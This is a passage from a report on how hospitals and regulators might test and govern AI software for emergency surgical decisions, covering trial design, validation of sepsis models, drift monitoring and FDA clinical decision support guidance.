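The developers first have to write down which patients the program may decide about. They might include adults whose ultrasound shows an inflamed gallbladder, and exclude pregnant women, anyone with signs of spreading infection and anyone whose heart records the program can't read. The woman with the weak heart would then see a surgeon as usual. If the program checks who is eligible, the developers have to test that check too. Otherwise the program could make decisions about patients unlike any in the tests.

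Before they see any results, they also have to choose how to judge the program. The ESORT measure, days alive and out of hospital, takes longer to collect than agreement with surgeons but is much closer to what patients care about.

### Past records and other hospitals

The developers can then test the program on past patients whose records they kept out of the training data. This test shows how well the program ranks patients by risk and whether its probabilities are accurate. The test can't show how patients would have done with the treatment they didn't receive, although instrumental variables can give a partial answer for groups.

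TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model, such as where the data came from and how they dealt with missing results. It sets no minimum accuracy, so a paper can follow every item and still describe a poor model.

A program that works at the hospital where it was developed may fail at another one. The best-known example is a sepsis program made by Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan and found, as mentioned earlier, that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, its AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than tossing a coin, to 0.83, which is good. A hospital could not have known how accurate the program would be without testing it on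 its own patients.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, while the second trains on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a test on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement on the worst earlier results. But accuracy still varied a lot between institutions, and the program produced a great many alerts, most of them false. The researchers advise every hospital that uses the program to test it locally. Local training makes this more important because it gives each hospital a slightly different program.

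Sepsis programs also show how a test can overstate how well software performs when it updates its predictions. Researchers often judge such a program by each patient's highest score during the hospital stay. If the score peaks after doctors have already started antibiotics, the test counts it as a successful warning even though it came too late to help. A test of a program that monitors patients for a strangulated bowel would need to count only warnings given before the surgeon had decided to operate.

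### Silent trials and first use by staff

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the software on current patients but hides its output from the staff who treat them. This can reveal problems that tests on past records miss. For example, a blood result may be recorded under the time a nurse took the sample, even though the laboratory reported it two hours later. A test on past records would then give the software the result two hours before anyone could have known it.

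The hospital can also count how often the program would interrupt staff, but it can't learn how they would respond or whether patients would benefit.

A few surgeons can then start using the software under close supervision. Under DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for this early live use, researchers should report how people used the software, what errors occurred and whether the software changed during the study. These studies are usually too small to show an effect on deaths, but they can reveal that surgeons are misreading the screen or examining patients less carefully.

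IDEAL, a framework for evaluating new operations, has five stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. Surgeons keep refining a new operation while they learn it, so the main comparative trial comes at the assessment stage, once the technique is stable. Waiting for a stable version makes sense for software too, because a trial of a program that changes every month doesn't show how well any one version works.

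### How large a randomised trial has to be

The developers of the gallbladder program may not need to show that it makes better decisions than surgeons. If it is faster and frees surgeons for other work, evidence that patients do no worse might be enough for a hospital. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin.

Suppose that 5% of eligible patients die within 90 days under usual care, an illustrative figure that is high for gallbladder disease but plausible for emergency surgery in general. The hospital will accept the program only if a trial shows that it raises this by no more than one percentage point. The researchers want an 80% chance of success if the program is exactly as safe as surgeons. They will accept a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a program that raises deaths by a full percentage point. The number of patients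 needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = about 7,450

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 2.5% and the 80%. The product 0.05 × 0.95 reflects how much the number of deaths varies by chance, and 0.01 is the margin. The trial needs about 14,900 patients in total. If 20 hospitals each had 150 eligible patients a year and every patient took part, recruitment would take five years, and by then the developers would probably have replaced the program.

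A margin of two percentage points would reduce the number to about 1,860 in each group, while a margin of half a point would raise it to about 29,800. A wider margin would make the trial cheaper, but even one percentage point allows ten additional deaths for every 1,000 patients. Patients should have a say in whether a faster decision is worth that risk.

A margin of one percentage point can allow a much larger rise in deaths among some patients. If the program and the surgeons would make the same choice for 80% of patients, any harm falls on the other 20%. An overall rise of one point then means a rise of five points in that group, which would double its death rate from 5% to 10%.

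This suggests a more efficient design. The surgeon and the program could each record a choice, and patients would be randomly assigned to one or the other only when the two disagreed. To rule out a five-point rise among those patients, the researchers would need about 300 in each group, which would mean screening about 3,000. A stricter two-point margin would mean screening about 18,600. Surgeons would have to accept that random assignment might overrule them, which is reasonable only when they are unsure which choice is better. They would need to be free to withdraw a patient if the right treatment was obvious to them for reasons the program couldn't take into account.

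A non-inferiority trial can also make bad software look safe if surgeons often overrule it, because patients in both groups then get much the same care. Suppose a program would raise the death rate by 1.5 percentage points if staff always followed it. If surgeons rejected half of the harmful recommendations, the measured increase would be only about 0.75 points. That result might justify letting the program make recommendations to surgeons, but not letting it replace them.

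Sometimes researchers have to randomise whole hospitals instead of individual patients, because a surgeon who learns from the program's advice about one patient may treat the next one differently. Randomising hospitals usually requires more patients. With 200 patients at each hospital, and 1% of the variation in outcomes due to differences between hospitals, the trial would need about three times as many as if it randomised individual patients.

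CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds items on AI to the usual reporting rules for randomised trials. Researchers should state which version of the software they tested, how it received its data, how staff used its output and what kinds of errors it made. Without the version number, a hospital can't tell whether the program it is buying is the one tested in the trial.

### Small groups and rare emergencies

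Even a trial of 14,900 patients would give imprecise results for small subgroups. If 5% of the patients have severe frailty, each arm will include about 370 of them. If 20% of these patients die within 90 days under usual care, the trial would have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise in the death rate of about eight percentage points, but it couldn't reliably rule out a smaller one. Severely frail patients are also the ones for whom emergency surgery looked most harmful in ESORT.

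Triage software raises a similar problem, because it must almost never miss an emergency. Suppose a hospital wants 95% confidence that a program misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the program missed exactly 1 in 1,000, its chance of getting through n emergencies without a miss would be 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. The test needs enough emergencies to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = about 3,000

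The program has to assess about 3,000 emergencies without missing one. If 5% of arrivals are emergencies, the hospital has to follow 60,000 arrivals, including those whom staff sent home, closely enough to know which were emergencies. If the program misses one, the number of emergencies needed rises to about 4,740.

A good program can easily fail this test. One that misses only 1 emergency in 2,000 has about a 22% chance of catching all 3,000. To give good programs a fair chance of passing, researchers would need a larger test that allowed a few misses.

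A program could also do well on the 3,000 emergencies overall and still be weak on one rare condition. If 30 of them are torn aortas and the program catches every one, its true miss rate for torn aortas could still be almost 10%. Proving that this rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 torn aortas. If one in every 10,000 arrivals has a torn aorta (an illustrative figure), finding that many would take about 30 million arrivals.

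For rare conditions and small groups, hospitals could pool their records, across countries if necessary. Developers could also write test cases, though these show only how the program handles cases somebody thought of. Where neither gives enough evidence, a hospital can exclude these patients from the program's decisions. But it can't exclude people with a torn aorta from automated triage, since nobody knows on arrival who has one. The hospital could instead send everyone with sudden, severe chest or back pain to a doctor, whatever the program advises.

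### Limited release, drift and withdrawal

After a successful trial, the hospital should use the program only for the kinds of patients included in the trial. It could start with weekday admissions, when a surgeon is free to step in, and extend the hours if the results remain good.

A program can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, a problem called drift. The laboratory may buy a new machine that gives slightly different readings, or a nearby hospital may close, bringing in older patients. A new antibiotic may make waiting safer than it was in the past records the program learned from.

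The hospital needs to decide in advance what results would lead it to investigate or withdraw the program. For example, a program might predict 40 complications among 400 patients in a month. Chance alone typically moves the actual number by about 6 in either direction. If the hospital investigates whenever there are more than 52 complications, it will have a false alarm about one month in 50. A hospital that monitored 20 such programs could expect about five false alarms a year.

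With a limit of 58, false alarms would be rare, but real problems could last longer. If the complication rate rose from 10% to 13%, the count would pass 58 in only about one month out of six. A hospital could use the lower limit to start an investigation and the higher one to suspend the program. A single error that the program should never make, such as choosing delay for a patient outside the agreed group, could also be grounds for suspension.

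These counts can't show whether patients would have done better without the program. To find out, the hospital could keep a random share of patients, perhaps 5%, under surgeons' usual care. That would also keep surgeons in practice for when the program is withdrawn and they have to take over.

### How far surgical software has got

Few surgical programs have gone beyond tests on past records. *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum* (Alghoul, Awad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 publications from 2019 to 2025, of which 47 were themselves reviews and eight were original studies. Two of the eight reported tests on outside data, and four included some prospective evidence, in which researchers followed patients forward in time. The review lists no randomised trials among the eight.

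Those numbers describe a small and unusual sample of the field. Alghoul and colleagues removed 2,124 of their 2,900 search results before formal screening, and the eight studies do not include the epilepsy trial described earlier. But De Simone and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate review, which searched for AI in emergency surgery up to March 2024. Their table lists 21 studies of tools for decisions before an operation. None is labelled as a randomised trial, and only the Brazilian test of POTTER is labelled as prospective. That test is also one of two studies labelled as including external validation. The other tested a program for detecting appendicitis on CT scans, using outside data from 26 patients.

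De Simone and colleagues found no robust evidence that the diagnostic programs had improved patients' outcomes or shortened the time to diagnosis. Part of the reason is that, as they point out, prospective studies have little dedicated funding, while a test on an existing database needs no new patients.

### When US law treats software as a medical device

American hospitals can use some decision software without the FDA having reviewed any evidence about it. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

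1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information about the patient, such as symptoms and test results, or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a clinician's decision or offers recommendations, without directing the decision.
4. It lets the clinician check the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

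The FDA sets out its interpretation in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that recommended a single treatment failed the third condition. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), some critics, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that the 2022 guidance added limits Congress had not written. The FDA still considers software that recommends a single treatment a device, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

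The table shows some of the FDA's examples.

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Lists drug, device and surgical options for heart failure, based on guidelines | Not a device, if the clinician can check the basis |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to treatment without surgery or to a spine surgeon | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Does the same for sudden back pain after an injury | Regulates it as a device |
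| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Decides from a radiologist's report and other findings whether to transfer a stroke patient | Regulates it as a device |
| Detects sepsis and alerts staff | Regulates it as a device |
| Uses signals from mother and baby to time a caesarean | Regulates it as a device |

The back pain example is hard to reconcile with the rule it is meant to illustrate, because whether a patient with chronic back pain should see a surgeon is often a matter of judgement, and there may be two reasonable answers. If only one option were appropriate, the patient would have little need for software to choose between them. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain how it will decide that a recommendation is the only appropriate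 one. A developer who interprets the rule generously could sell software that steers thousands of people towards or away from surgery without first showing the FDA that it works.

Urgency also matters. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public meeting in March, FDA staff explain that the program for sudden back pain fails the fourth condition. The FDA reasons that clinicians in a hurry have too little time to check the software and are more likely to accept its errors. That is plausible, but doctors who have time to check a recommendation may still not check it properly. The doctors in Pakistan who followed planted errors were working on written cases, with no patient waiting.

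The gallbladder program would be a borderline case. If it analyzed the ultrasound images itself, it would be a device. If it used the radiologist's report and recommended surgery within two days, the answer might depend on whether the FDA considered that decision urgent. If it booked the operation unless a surgeon objected, it would probably fail the third condition, because it would direct the decision instead of supporting it.

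The FDA also expects developers to explain their software. In one of its examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program counts as a device because clinicians can't see which information it used, which factors mattered most or whether the test data were separate from the training data. Many language models would have trouble meeting that standard.

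### Routes to the US market and later updates

Software that counts as a device usually reaches the market by one of three routes. Under the 510(k) route, the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk, which can then serve as the comparison for later 510(k) applications. Premarket approval is the most demanding route and is for high-risk devices.

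Lee and colleagues found that 44 of the 49 surgical robots had used the 510(k) route and five the De Novo route, mostly without clinical data. They warn of "predicate creep", in which small differences between each product and the last add up until the latest is very different from the original. The same could happen with decision software. A program that lists patients for review could serve as the comparison for one that ranks them, which could then serve as the comparison for one that books operations, without a trial of any of them.

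Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that in January the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. The decision support guidance of 29 January still refers readers to an international document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance, so the withdrawal may make little difference to careful developers.

A company normally has to submit a new application to the FDA before making a significant change to a device. Since 2022, the law has allowed it to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This suits software that needs regular retraining. But the retrained program is not exactly the one tested in the trial, so a hospital should at least run the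 new version without using its output in patients' care before switching to it. A change that extends the program to new kinds of patients should require a new trial.

None of these routes settles whether a program may make a medical decision alone, because the FDA regulates devices, while the states license doctors and govern medical practice. Lee and colleagues mention a concern that Level 4 and Level 5 robots might count as practising medicine because they would make independent decisions. Software that decided who should have an operation would raise the same concern, even without a robot. Even if the FDA authorised the software, a state could require a licensed doctor to make the decision.

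### Matching the evidence to the delegation

The amount of evidence needed should depend on how much of the decision the software makes. The table below is this report's own synthesis, not an official standard. It covers emergency triage and decisions about whether and when to operate.

| Degree of delegation | Evidence before use | Evidence during use |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Accurate probabilities on past records, at other hospitals and in a local silent trial | Regular calibration checks |
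| Recommends | All of the above, a live test of how staff respond to the advice, and a randomised trial with patient outcomes | Outcomes for patients whose doctors accepted the advice and for those whose doctors rejected it |
| Acts unless overruled | All of the above, with a trial that uses the real time limit for a veto and shows that patients do no worse by more than an agreed margin | How often nobody responded in time, and preset limits for returning to recommendations only |
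| Acts alone within stated limits | All of the above, with a trial in which staff do not overrule the software, enough patients from each important group, and a test of whether it recognises patients outside its limits | Random checks by experts, a comparison group under usual care, and a named person who can switch it off |

A hospital could reasonably accept less evidence when errors are easy to correct, such as when software only reorders a queue of scans. The FDA authorised the diabetic eye screening program based on an accuracy study, without a trial of whether it saved patients' sight. That was defensible because the disease progresses slowly and patients are screened every year.

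Removing an organ such as the gallbladder is irreversible, and a patient who waits too long for surgery may not get another chance. The evidence should therefore also cover patients for whom the software advises against surgery, because a surgical database would not include them.

A hospital could also delegate only one of the possible decisions. The gallbladder program might book early operations itself but refer patients to a surgeon whenever it recommends a delay. The trial would still have to measure the harm from unnecessary early surgery, but the hospital wouldn't have to rely on the program to decide which patients could safely wait.
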